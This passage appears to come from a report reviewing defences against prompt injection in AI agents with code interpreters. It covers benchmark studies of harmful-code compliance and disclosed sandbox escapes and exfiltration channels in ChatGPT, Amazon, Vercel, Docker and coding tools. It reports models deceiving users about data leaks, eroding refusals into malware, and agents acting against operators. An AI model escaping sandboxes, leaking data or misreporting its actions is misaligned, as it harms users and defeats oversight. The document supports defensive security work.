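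The protection depends on how narrow the functions are. A function that runs any database query would hardly restrict the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that can only search for files and move them. An injected instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

In the strictest version, the model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never sees their results, so text in the data cannot influence it. Developers then have to do most of the work in advance, and the assistant loses the flexibility that made a language model attractive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and that it is more productive to ask which limited agents are still useful. The loss is large for an owner who wants to ask anything about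 the file, but very small for one who wants the same chart every month.

Even a tightly restricted format may let an attacker's instructions through. In one of the paper's designs, a coding agent receives untrusted documentation only as formal descriptions, with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), commenting on the paper in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suspects that a creative attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a name that short.

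### How CaMeL tracks data

A more flexible approach lets the model choose its own steps, but only before it reads any untrusted text. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends this and adds that each step should have only the tool it needs, so that the agent cannot send email during a step that only needs the calculator. Injected text can then no longer add a step, but it can still corrupt the data that one step passes to the next, including a recipient's address.

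CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses that gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
message = get_last_email()
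address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

A planning model writes the program from the user's request alone and never receives the email. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. It labels the email as untrusted because anyone could have written it. On the second line of the program, a separate "quarantined" model reads the email. This model cannot call any tools, and its output must have the form of an email address. The interpreter labels that address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.

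Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Here the policy always allows fetching an email but allows sending one only to a trusted recipient. The reminder goes out if Bob's address is already among the user's known contacts, but if an attacker has substituted an unknown address, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user. Labels can also record who may read a value, so a policy could let the customer list go only to the shop's accountant.

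### Tests of CaMeL

According to its designers, CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates assistants with tools for office work, messaging, banking and travel. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 combinations that each pair a task with an injected goal. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the harmful action.

Several groups have since run CaMeL themselves. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested it on 15 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, most of them small. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking tasks on two models with CaMeL's policies off and then on. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and tested five models without setting any policies.

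| Test | Comparison | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No defence, then CaMeL | 16.66%, then 0.14% | 59.4%, then 24.9% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without policies, then with them | 5 of 622 runs, then 0 of 588 | 67% and 71% on the two models, then 37.5% on both |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | No defence, then CaMeL on each agent | 12.9%, then 0.2% | Fewer with CaMeL, but with smaller losses for the strongest models |

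CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in these tests, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. In Xu and colleagues' test, part of the loss came from small models that could not write working programs. With the worst model, 68% of attempts produced nothing that would run. The average task also used more than three times as much text as without a defence. Better models should reduce these problems, as Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest, but probably won't eliminate them. In Garby and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 wrote usable programs, yet the number of tasks it completed still fell by almost half once the policies were on.

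Planning in advance provides much of the protection. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 banking combinations needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never include, so these attacks generally fail even without policies. Planning in advance also caused most of the failed tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined, because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. The forty badly formatted dates in the shop's spreadsheet are an example of this problem. An agent with an ordinary interpreter can revise its code after the error, while a CaMeL program has to allow for such dates beforehand.

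AgentDojo's standard attacks are no longer very hard for the best models to resist. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any added defence, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might still succeed. None of these tests involved open-ended data analysis in ordinary Python, so the drawbacks of a defence could be quite different for a code interpreter.

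### Policies and gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write its policies and keep them up to date. Like NVIDIA's red team, they also worry that users will tire of approval prompts. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a system that has the agent's own model write and update the policies, and attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models.

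Their alternative, CapLite, derives the policy from the tools' names and descriptions by fixed rules. A tool whose name begins with "get" or "search" counts as reading, and one whose name begins with "send" or "pay" counts as writing. The model must commit to every write before it reads any results, and CapLite permits a write only if the recipient, amount or other target appears in the user's request or the user confirms it. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts. Nobody has to write policies for CapLite, but it still makes the model less useful. It completed 28.1% of the ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL.

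Garby and colleagues try to recover some of that usefulness with "endorsement", which lets the planning model approve one particular use of untrusted information before it sees any outside data. For example, it may approve paying a bill whose details are in a file. With one model, this raised completed banking runs from 30 to 36 out of 48. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against their agent. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from cannot settle such cases, because the user did ask the agent to act on the file.

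They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. For example, it might start with the answer "rich" and change it only if the bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the answer as secret only if it changes, so an unchanged "rich" still counts as public. Garby and colleagues address this with an interpreter and a mathematical proof that its labels follow data through such cases.

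Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap in how agents pass requests to each other. One CaMeL agent can paste untrusted text into its request to a second agent, which then treats the whole request as coming from its user. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in their test worked this way. These attacks failed once the researchers made agents pass untrusted text separately from instructions.

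### Attacks that only change the answer

An attacker may only want the model to give a misleading reply. CaMeL can check where a summary is sent, but the quarantined model writes the summary after reading the attacker's text, which could distort it. Xu and colleagues leave this problem out of scope, and CapLite does not restrict the wording of messages. Meta's rule does not cover misinformation in a reply, which Meta counts among the less serious outcomes. That may be fair for a restaurant recommendation, but less so if the shop owner orders stock based on the answer.

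Chang and colleagues had a model rewrite 40 AgentDojo cases to make the injections subtler. The new instructions stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. With no defence, GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted all 40 original attacks, but 17.5% of the rewritten ones succeeded. With CaMeL as the defence, only 2.5% succeeded, but the agent completed just 27.5% of its tasks, which left fewer actions for an attacker to alter.

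One defense is to limit what a single piece of text can affect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each document to a separate copy of the model that can answer only yes or no, for example to whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can then cause its own misclassification but cannot affect the others. For the revenue chart, no model needs to read the delivery notes. The scaffolding can give the model only the column names and types, and ordinary code can add up the sales. But if the owner asks what customers have been complaining about, a model has to read the notes, and a customer can influence the summary by writing a note aimed at the model.

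## Controlled experiments: what models do when they are given an interpreter

CaMeL and similar defences assume that a model may do what an attacker wants. Researchers can measure how often it does so by giving a model an interpreter, sending it harmful requests and recording what happens. The rates they report depend heavily on what they count as harm. A model may agree to a request but write code that crashes, or it may write working code that damages only a disposable container.

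### The tests of 2024

One of the earliest tests, Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), includes 500 requests to misuse an interpreter, 100 in each of five categories. The categories are escaping from the container, gaining higher privileges, attacking other systems, keeping a foothold on a machine after breaking in, and deceiving people, for example by phishing. A second language model, known as a judge, read each reply and decided whether the tested model had complied. The tested models complied with 13% to 47% of the requests, and 35% on average.

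Nobody ran the code, which made the test cheap, safe and easy to repeat, but also meant that an escape attempt that could never work counted the same as a working one. For some requests, it is hard to tell what would count as compliance. One published example asks for a sandbox escape that contains no harmful content.

Bhatt and colleagues regard a hardened sandbox as the first priority and refusals as an additional layer. They think refusals may be important against phishing and attacks on other systems, since code can do both without escaping the sandbox. A sandbox with no network access would also stop both. Training a model to refuse more can also make it refuse legitimate requests. In a related test of legitimate security questions that only sounded suspicious, several models refused fewer than 15%, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%.

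*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had agents run the code. Its 4,050 tests cover 25 scenarios, from deleting a system file to running a program with a known security weakness. The researchers wrote or generated 30 pieces of Python for each scenario. They translated most into Bash and all into English, as both a short summary and a step-by-step description. When the agent had finished, a script inspected the container, for instance to see whether a file had been deleted, and recorded a refusal, a failed execution or a successful attack.

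Across 19 combinations of model and scaffolding, agents refused most often when the request contained an obvious warning sign, such as the name of a sensitive system file or a web address with the word "malicious" in it. They refused less often when the researchers replaced such addresses with random characters. Agents were also more likely to carry out a harmful action described in English than the same action written as code. Stronger models such as GPT-4 generally refused more often.

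The success rates were high overall, but they include scenarios with fairly ordinary faults, such as a missing default case for unexpected input or a list that contains the same key twice. A developer who asks an agent to run such a program probably wants it run. Guo and colleagues reply that buggy code can create weaknesses once somebody builds it into a real system. That is true, but their test did not observe this harm, which would occur later and elsewhere.

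The models in both papers are several generations old, so their rates shouldn't be used to judge current products. The RedCode tests are now used mainly in newer studies. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) applies them in automated attacks on coding agents. People who checked its apparent successes at producing malware found that most were fairly complete, but that the judge model had also accepted fragments and outlines. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen sets of malicious-code requests from 2023 to 2025, so researchers now have many alternatives to RedCode.

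### CIRCLE: using up the interpreter's resources

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested the hosted interpreters that OpenAI and Google offer with their models, using 1,260 requests designed to exhaust processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty of the requests are direct, and the other 1,200 combine 60 tasks with 20 cover stories, such as an engineer who needs the load to tune a group of servers. GPT-4.1, itself one of the seven models tested, then sorted the results into six classes.

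| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out | Asked for details | Wrote inadequate code | Offered a safer task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 0.6% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 10.5% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 14.7% | 37.9% | 1.1% |
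| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 37.1% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 26.7% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% | 18.7% | 1.7% |

Chua finds it paradoxical that o4-mini refused most often and also completed by far the most tasks. The other columns largely explain this. The model almost never asked for details and seldom wrote inadequate code, so it completed most of the tasks it didn't refuse. GPT-4.1 Mini answered more than a third of the requests with a question. The benchmark therefore rates a model that programs well as less safe than one that makes mistakes or asks for details.

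It is also doubtful that the models should have refused. One task is to create a million small data tables and report how much memory they use, which a software engineer might well want to know. Chua kept the requests within the usual limits of a hosted interpreter, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory and no network access, so that they would do little real harm. Any task a model completed therefore stayed within the sandbox's limits. In the example he prints, the model reports the dimensions of an array just under 2 GB, and nothing else happens. He reports no slowdown for other customers or damage to the provider's machines, and there is little reason to expect either if the provider caps each session's resources.

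A developer who opens an interpreter to the public could still face a larger bill. But OpenAI charged about $0.03 per session at the time, so the bill would probably depend more on the number of sessions than on how much computation each one used.

The timeouts depend as much on the provider as on the model. Google documented a limit of 30 seconds, while Chua found no stated limit for OpenAI, and all three Gemini models timed out more often than any of OpenAI's. One of the direct requests is for a loop lasting 90 to 150 seconds, which no model could complete on Google's service. If the provider stops that job after 30 seconds, its limit has worked, but the benchmark still treats the timeout as a sign of possible resource exhaustion. The paper also gives two values for its own time limit, five minutes where it describes how the requests ran and three minutes where it defines a timeout, so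 it is unclear how a four-minute job would have been counted.

Chua concludes that cover stories weaken the models' defences, but the completion rates he compares, 25.0% for direct requests and 16.0% for disguised ones, match those of Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, not the seven models together. So do the timeout rates of 6.7% and 29.3%. The evidence from refusals is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused direct requests more often than disguised ones, while o4-mini refused about 7% of the disguised requests and hardly any of the direct ones. Each model received only 60 direct requests, so a single answer changes its rate by 1.7 percentage points.

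The better-supported finding is that these models rarely treated heavy computation as a reason to refuse. A provider that wants to prevent heavy computation has to enforce limits on it itself.

### CIBER: four attacks on two interpreters

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) ran 57,000 tests on two interpreters with very different protection, using harmful tasks from RedCode. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct, unfiltered access to the machine's terminal. OpenCodeInterpreter checks the code for forbidden syntax and runs it in a sandbox. OpenInterpreter was tested with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and OpenCodeInterpreter with three small models made for the purpose.

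After each test, scripts checked the container for changes, for example by comparing configuration files with clean copies or listing the programs still running. A harmful change counted as a successful attack, whatever the model had said. If the model agreed but nothing changed, the researchers recorded an attempt. This method catches a model that apologises, says it cannot help and runs the code anyway. But it fits some scenarios badly, such as reading a file, which changes nothing. Under the published rule, that should count only as an attempt, yet the paper lists reading sensitive files among the scenarios where attacks succeed most, without explaining how the researchers scored these cases.

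The four attacks assume attackers with very different powers:

- **Direct request.** The user asks for the harmful action in insistent or friendly wording. The paper calls this direct prompt injection, but no third party has hidden anything in what the model reads.
- **False history.** The attacker inserts an invented conversation in which the assistant has already done something similar and received thanks for it.
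- **Planted rule.** The attacker adds a rule to the developer's standing instructions, so that a certain word sets off the harmful action.
- **Tampering with the loop.** The attacker changes what passes between the model and the interpreter.

The researchers tampered with each interpreter differently. With OpenInterpreter, they falsified the results that the model received, so the model still had to write the harmful code itself. With OpenCodeInterpreter, they replaced the model's code with their own before it ran. The model had no chance to refuse, so this version mainly tests whether the filter and sandbox stop harmful code. Consistent with this, the attack on one of the small models succeeded in 75.7% of tests regardless of how the researchers worded the request. The rejections in those tests presumably came from the filter.

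Someone who can replace code before it reaches the interpreter already controls part of the scaffolding and has little need to persuade a model. The shop owner therefore can't use the figure to estimate how likely a model is to obey an instruction hidden in a delivery note.

#### Descriptions, plain instructions and code

Averaged over the six models and four attacks, requests succeeded 62.5% of the time when they described the code step by step in English, 55.6% when they gave a plain instruction, and 48.4% when they supplied the code itself. Ba and colleagues call the description a natural language disguise because it contains no code for a filter to recognise. OpenCodeInterpreter behaved in this way, rejecting about 37.5% of direct requests that contained code but only 14.6% of those that described it.

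Disguise is probably only part of the explanation. Across all the tests, the rejection rate was 5.6 points lower for descriptions than for code, and the success rate was 14.1 points higher. More than half of the gap in success rates must therefore come from attempts that failed for reasons other than rejection. A detailed description may help a weak model write a working program, which is how Guo and colleagues explained a similar result. GPT-3.5-Turbo also went against the trend. When the user asked directly, it carried out 90.0% of the requests that contained code and 82.3% of those that described the code instead.

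#### Does the safer interpreter help?

To separate the effect of the interpreter from that of the model, Ba and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on OpenCodeInterpreter, using plain instructions. These are the success rates for the same model on both:

| Attack | OpenCodeInterpreter | OpenInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| False history | 66.9% | 87.1% |
| Tampering with the loop | 72.4% | 69.6% |
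| Planted rule | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Overall | 60.0% | 63.2% |

The paper concludes that a secure design provides a "safety floor". The result for false histories supports this, with a difference of about 20 points. But the overall difference is only 3.2 points, and two of the four attacks succeeded more often on the interpreter with the filter and sandbox. (The figures in the tampering row are not directly comparable, for the reason given above.) Much of what the tests count as harm, such as deleting a file, also happens inside the container, where a sandbox may well allow it.

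GPT-5-mini had the lowest overall attack success rate, 48.0%, even on the unprotected interpreter, and it refused 22.5% of the requests. GPT-4o had the highest, 69.3%. The three small models had rates of around 50%, partly because they were poor at following the planted rule, which took effect in at most 7.6% of their tests, compared with 65.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same interpreter. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is too weak to do what the attacker wants.

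All 57,000 tests were attacks, so a success rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of real sessions go wrong. Estimating that share would also require data on how many real sessions contain an attack, and of which kind, which none of the benchmarks includes. A public service may receive malicious requests every day, while an analyst who works only with her own files may never encounter one.

### The same model with and without scaffolding

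CIBER compares two interpreters, but it does not compare either with a text-only model. RedCode includes such a comparison for 160 requests to write malware. All nine models refused less often as agents than on their own. For GPT-3.5 the refusal rate fell from 87.5% to 30.6%, and for Mistral-7B from 23.1% to zero. Most of the others changed little. GPT-4o, for example, went from 19.4% to 18.1%, and Claude Opus from 98.9% to 96.9%.

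The scaffolding showed this agent the judge's score and comments and let it revise the program. An ordinary product wouldn't give the model this feedback, so the results may exaggerate the effect of access to an interpreter alone.

In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with JAWS-Bench, their own set of malicious requests. They sent the requests to seven models, first directly and then inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model classified the resulting program as harmful, whether or not it ran. The judge seems fairly reliable, as it disagreed with human reviewers on only 3 of 100 samples. The table covers openly malicious requests.

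| Model | Success without an agent | Success with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% |
| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% |
| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 72.5% |

The paper reports that an agent makes attacks 1.6 times as successful on average. This figure is the average of the seven models' ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models that started from a low rate. The average success rate rises from 31.4% to 44.8%, a factor of about 1.4.

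Saha and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why. They describe a pattern in which the model first refuses, and the scaffolding, which they had set to run without human input, then sends an automatic message to continue. The model begins to plan, proposes writing an educational version, and expands this over the following steps into a complete program. The increase may therefore be due as much to the automatic message as to the ability to run code. Ending the session after a refusal would remove this problem, and the researchers recommend that agents preserve refusals from one step to the next.

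GPT-4.1 is the exception, but it was not necessarily safer as an agent. According to the logs, it still agreed to about 35% of the requests. It often stopped to ask a question and never wrote the files because nobody was there to answer, whereas a real user who wanted the program would have replied.

#### When the malicious code is already there

Coding agents usually work on existing projects, so Saha and colleagues also varied what the agent found in its folder. They used 182 requests with an empty folder, 100 single files of malicious code with a part missing, and 180 larger malicious projects with one function removed. These are the averages for six models:

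| Starting point | Agent agreed | Judge found the result harmful | Harmful program ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 60.5% | 57.8% | 27.2% |
| One unfinished file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 4.3% |
| Project with one function missing | 84.0% | 74.1% | 31.3% |

Agents agreed more often when the malicious code was already there, probably because filling in a missing function looks like ordinary programming. The low figure for single files that ran has more to do with editing mistakes, since in about half of these tests the agent failed at least once to insert its code in the right place.

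A program that runs without errors in a restricted container might still fail against a real target. Someone who can supply most of a malicious project also needs less help than a beginner. But a sandbox offers little protection, because the user can copy the finished program and run it elsewhere. Refusals matter much more here than for the heavy computations in CIRCLE, where the provider can stop the job.

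Saha and colleagues instructed the agent to check the request and the existing files for possible harm before starting work. On the larger projects, the share of requests accepted fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models, but barely changed for Qwen3-235B. They don't report how many legitimate tasks the agents then refused, which a developer would want to know before using the instruction. Guo and colleagues had found that similar instructions had some effect but left the attack success rate high.

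The choice of scaffolding also matters, even though GPT-4.1 had similar overall success rates in OpenHands (32.0%) and another agent, SWE-agent (31.3%). When requests openly named the malicious purpose, the rate was 15.0% in OpenHands and 28.8% in SWE-agent. When they described the purpose without naming it, the rates were 49.0% and 33.3%. The researchers also tested a Codex agent, but with a different model, so its result cannot show the effect of the scaffolding.

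There is little other evidence to compare this with. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* reviews thirteen sets and reports that only JAWS-Bench combines coding agents with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. The experiments also leave out protections that a commercial product might add, such as a separate system that screens requests or a ban on accounts that keep sending malicious ones, so they cannot show how many of the successful attacks a well-configured product would have stopped.

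### What Anthropic reports about newer models

Developers test more recent models themselves and publish the results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes tests in Claude Code and in settings where the model operates a computer. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often, and it helped most often with harmless security tasks and with "dual-use" ones, which can serve attack or defence.

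The card's executive summary ranks the models on these tests but doesn't give the rates, so readers can't tell from it how large the difference is. The two results may well have the same cause, since a model that is more willing to help with security work in general will probably also help some people who intend harm. Bhatt and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2024.

Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it applies in production. The ranking therefore describes the model's own behaviour, and a malicious user of the finished product might get less help. Companies rarely make this distinction so clearly, and it helps anyone deciding how much to rely on the model alone.

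The prompt injection results were better. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt injection test in the card, although Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. This claim comes from the company that sells the model, but if true, it would help with accidents, which hardly any of the benchmarks above examine.

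The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's successor to Opus 5.5, includes a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, according to the blogger thezvi's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Developers download ready-made code from these registries, so one harmful upload could reach many machines. An operator who lets an agent install packages from a registry should therefore check that the agent cannot also upload to it.

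## Security research on deployed products: flaws found in execution environments

Security researchers look for faults in the product around the model, whereas benchmarks mostly measure what the model itself will do. One working example is enough to show that a fault exists. Researchers usually tell the vendor before they publish. Many flaws then get a CVE number, which is an identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score out of 10. Most of the findings from 2026 involve an assumption that held for the obvious attack route but failed for a less obvious one.

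### Assumption: no network means no egress

OpenAI says that the environment in which ChatGPT runs Python cannot make direct outbound network requests. On 30 March 2026 the security company Check Point published a way around this restriction. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that ordinary connections failed, but code in the container could still look up domain names through DNS. A lookup passes through a chain of servers to one that the domain's owner controls, so the owner receives any data included in the name. The answers can carry data back, so the researchers could also send commands into the container and collect the results without the commands or results appearing in the chat.

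The attack worked only if the victim brought the attacker's instructions into the conversation. People often copy prompts from websites, and the researchers suggest that an attacker could post a malicious prompt disguised as a productivity aid or a way to unlock paid features. An attacker could also hide the instructions in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that one person configures and others use. Once the instructions were in the conversation, the user's messages, text from uploaded files and the model's conclusions could leak.

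Check Point Research built a demonstration GPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results and described symptoms, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally shows an approval prompt before a GPT sends data to an outside service, but none appeared. According to the researchers, the model operated as if its environment could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer. When the user asked whether the file had been sent anywhere, the model answered that it had not.

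OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the report came out. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there is no evidence of malicious use.

Willison (2026) reported on 26 January, in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, that outbound access from code was entirely blocked, although name lookups probably still worked at the time. An operator who tests a sandbox only by trying to open a web page from inside it can easily miss the same gap.

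Amazon sells a comparable interpreter, AgentCore Code Interpreter, to companies that build agents. According to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), the security company BeyondTrust found that the interpreter's sandbox mode also allowed outbound name lookups, even though it was set to allow no network access. BeyondTrust told Amazon in September 2025, a month after the product's launch, and published the flaw in March 2026 with a severity score of 7.5. An attacker would need a way to get code of their choosing into the interpreter. How much that code could reach depends on the permissions the customer has given the interpreter in Amazon's cloud. With broad permissions, it could read stored customer records and send them out, or delete parts of the customer's systems.

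Amazon replied that the product works as intended. It advises customers who need complete isolation to switch to a mode that runs the interpreter inside a private network they control, and to filter name lookups with a DNS firewall.

### Assumption: separate containers mean separate users

ChatGPT's containers cannot contact each other directly, but they installed packages through a shared internal service running Artifactory, a commercial package store. In September 2026 Check Point reported that containers belonging to different accounts could use the store to exchange messages. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach text or other data to an item in the store, and any other container could read it moments later.

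An attacker could leave instructions on the clipboard and later collect stolen data from it if the victim's session had been instructed to check there. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to give the session that instruction: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its configuration. A single ordinary message then triggered the hidden task, which ChatGPT carried out in the same turn as its reply.

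The attacker could obtain whatever the victim's session was allowed to read. That included at least the conversation, and many users also connect Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub or their email. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT read messages from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed them to the attacker's own ChatGPT session. The attacker didn't need a password, or a server to receive the data. The security company Radware demonstrated an earlier attack on ChatGPT in September 2025 that did need such a server, but the victim didn't have to paste or open anything unusual, because the instructions arrived in an email that the agent read.

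Both containers used a service that OpenAI had deliberately made available to them. No code broke out of either container, so a stronger kernel boundary would not have helped. The data was stored in the service, so deleting a container at the end of the session would not necessarily have removed it. Giving containers read-only access to the service would probably have closed the channel.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the store out of service, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point completed its report. Check Point warns that other assistants may have the same kind of shared service. The one relevant defence available to users is ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. With it on, a user who had asked for a recipe would at least have had reason to be suspicious of a request to search their email.

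### Assumption: the allowlist is enforced

Vercel, a cloud company, sells a sandbox that gives each session its own Firecracker microVM. A firewall outside the microVM controls where the code can connect. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* says this firewall applies the same rules to name lookups as to other traffic, which should rule out the leak BeyondTrust found at Amazon.

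In October 2026 the security startup AIR found another way to get data out of a sandbox. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the attack uses digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to each other. Code in the sandbox sends a specially made certificate to a server on the allowlist. The certificate causes that server to make a request that carries the data to the attacker's server. The firewall does not block the attack because the sandbox itself has contacted only an approved server.

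The attack requires an agent that is already working against its operator, either because of an injected instruction or on its own, and an approved server that handles certificates in this way. Because that server makes the forbidden request, it is hard to say how much of the problem Vercel can solve alone. AIR's chief technology officer, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because it was unclear how to make a patch. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so this is only AIR's account. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out, and thought the flaw had existed for a long time.

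The finding affects only customers who use an allowlist, one of three network policies in Vercel's documentation. The default policy allows all connections, so an attacker has no restriction to bypass. The strictest blocks all traffic, including name lookups, so an attacker has no approved server to misuse. The documentation already warns of another limit to the allowlist. The firewall checks the site name used to set up a connection, but several sites can share one server, so a request can reach a different site from the one checked.

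Vercel had invited attacks on this firewall two months earlier. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes a two-week challenge to escape the microVM or defeat the firewall, with rewards totalling $1 million. Access to another customer's data would earn up to $50,000. Vercel (2026) required a live demonstration for any payment. The challenge closed on 1 September, about six weeks before AIR published. Two weeks is a short time to find every way through a firewall, even with a large reward.

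Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, had a flaw that could expose credentials. A proxy outside the agent's microVM adds credentials to the agent's requests, much as NVIDIA's red team recommends. Developers can also install third-party kits to configure an agent. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that a change to a kit could make the proxy send a credential to a destination the developer had never approved, without asking for approval again. To exploit this, an attacker would have to compromise a kit that the developer already used.

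The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. An attacker could run up charges with a stolen key for a model provider or, depending on its permissions, use a stolen GitHub token to read private source code. Kennedy demonstrated the leak with a test key for Anthropic's service. Keeping a key out of the sandbox protects it only if the proxy also checks where it sends the key. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026, and version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations.

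### Assumption: only code inside the sandbox matters

A coding agent's sandbox typically lets the agent write in the project folder and protects the rest of the computer. But programs outside the sandbox also read that folder, and some run code they find there. The code editor may find and start the project's copy of Python, and Git, which most programmers use to record changes, can run helper programs named in a project's settings. An agent can therefore stay within its limits and still write a file that one of these programs runs with the user's full access.

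Pillar Security published seven findings on 20 July 2026, most of them of this kind. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) covers four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

| Product | What the sandbox's designers overlooked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Its Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, started a copy of Python that the agent had altered | Fixed |
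| Cursor | Rules protected Git's settings by folder name, and Git accepts other names | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | It ran hooks from a configuration file that the agent could write | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written, even in "Secure Mode" | Severity lowered |
| Antigravity | The macOS rules permitted everything they did not expressly forbid, and missed some ways to start programs outside | Severity lowered |
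| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could ask Docker, which runs outside the sandbox with wide powers, to do work for it | Fixed |
| Codex CLI | A list of "safe" commands went by name, although one of them could do harm with certain options | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |

In each case an attacker first has to get an instruction to the agent, for example through a project's notes or a package the project uses. If the agent obeys, the attacker can reach whatever the developer can reach from that machine, which may include source code, SSH keys, logged-in browser sessions and production systems. The overview shows what happens after a successful injection but gives no figure for how often the agents followed such instructions.

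The response to the Docker finding is less clear than the table suggests. Cohen and colleagues list the finding, which concerns three products from three companies, as fixed, but they link to only one advisory. Users can check the release notes of the product they use for a fix.

NVIDIA's red team recommends running the whole development program in the sandbox. This would have stopped most of these attacks, because the program that ran the planted file would also have been confined, but it would not have stopped the attack through Docker. Cohen and colleagues add that developers need to know which files the agent created, because a project's settings used to come from people, and other people could review them.

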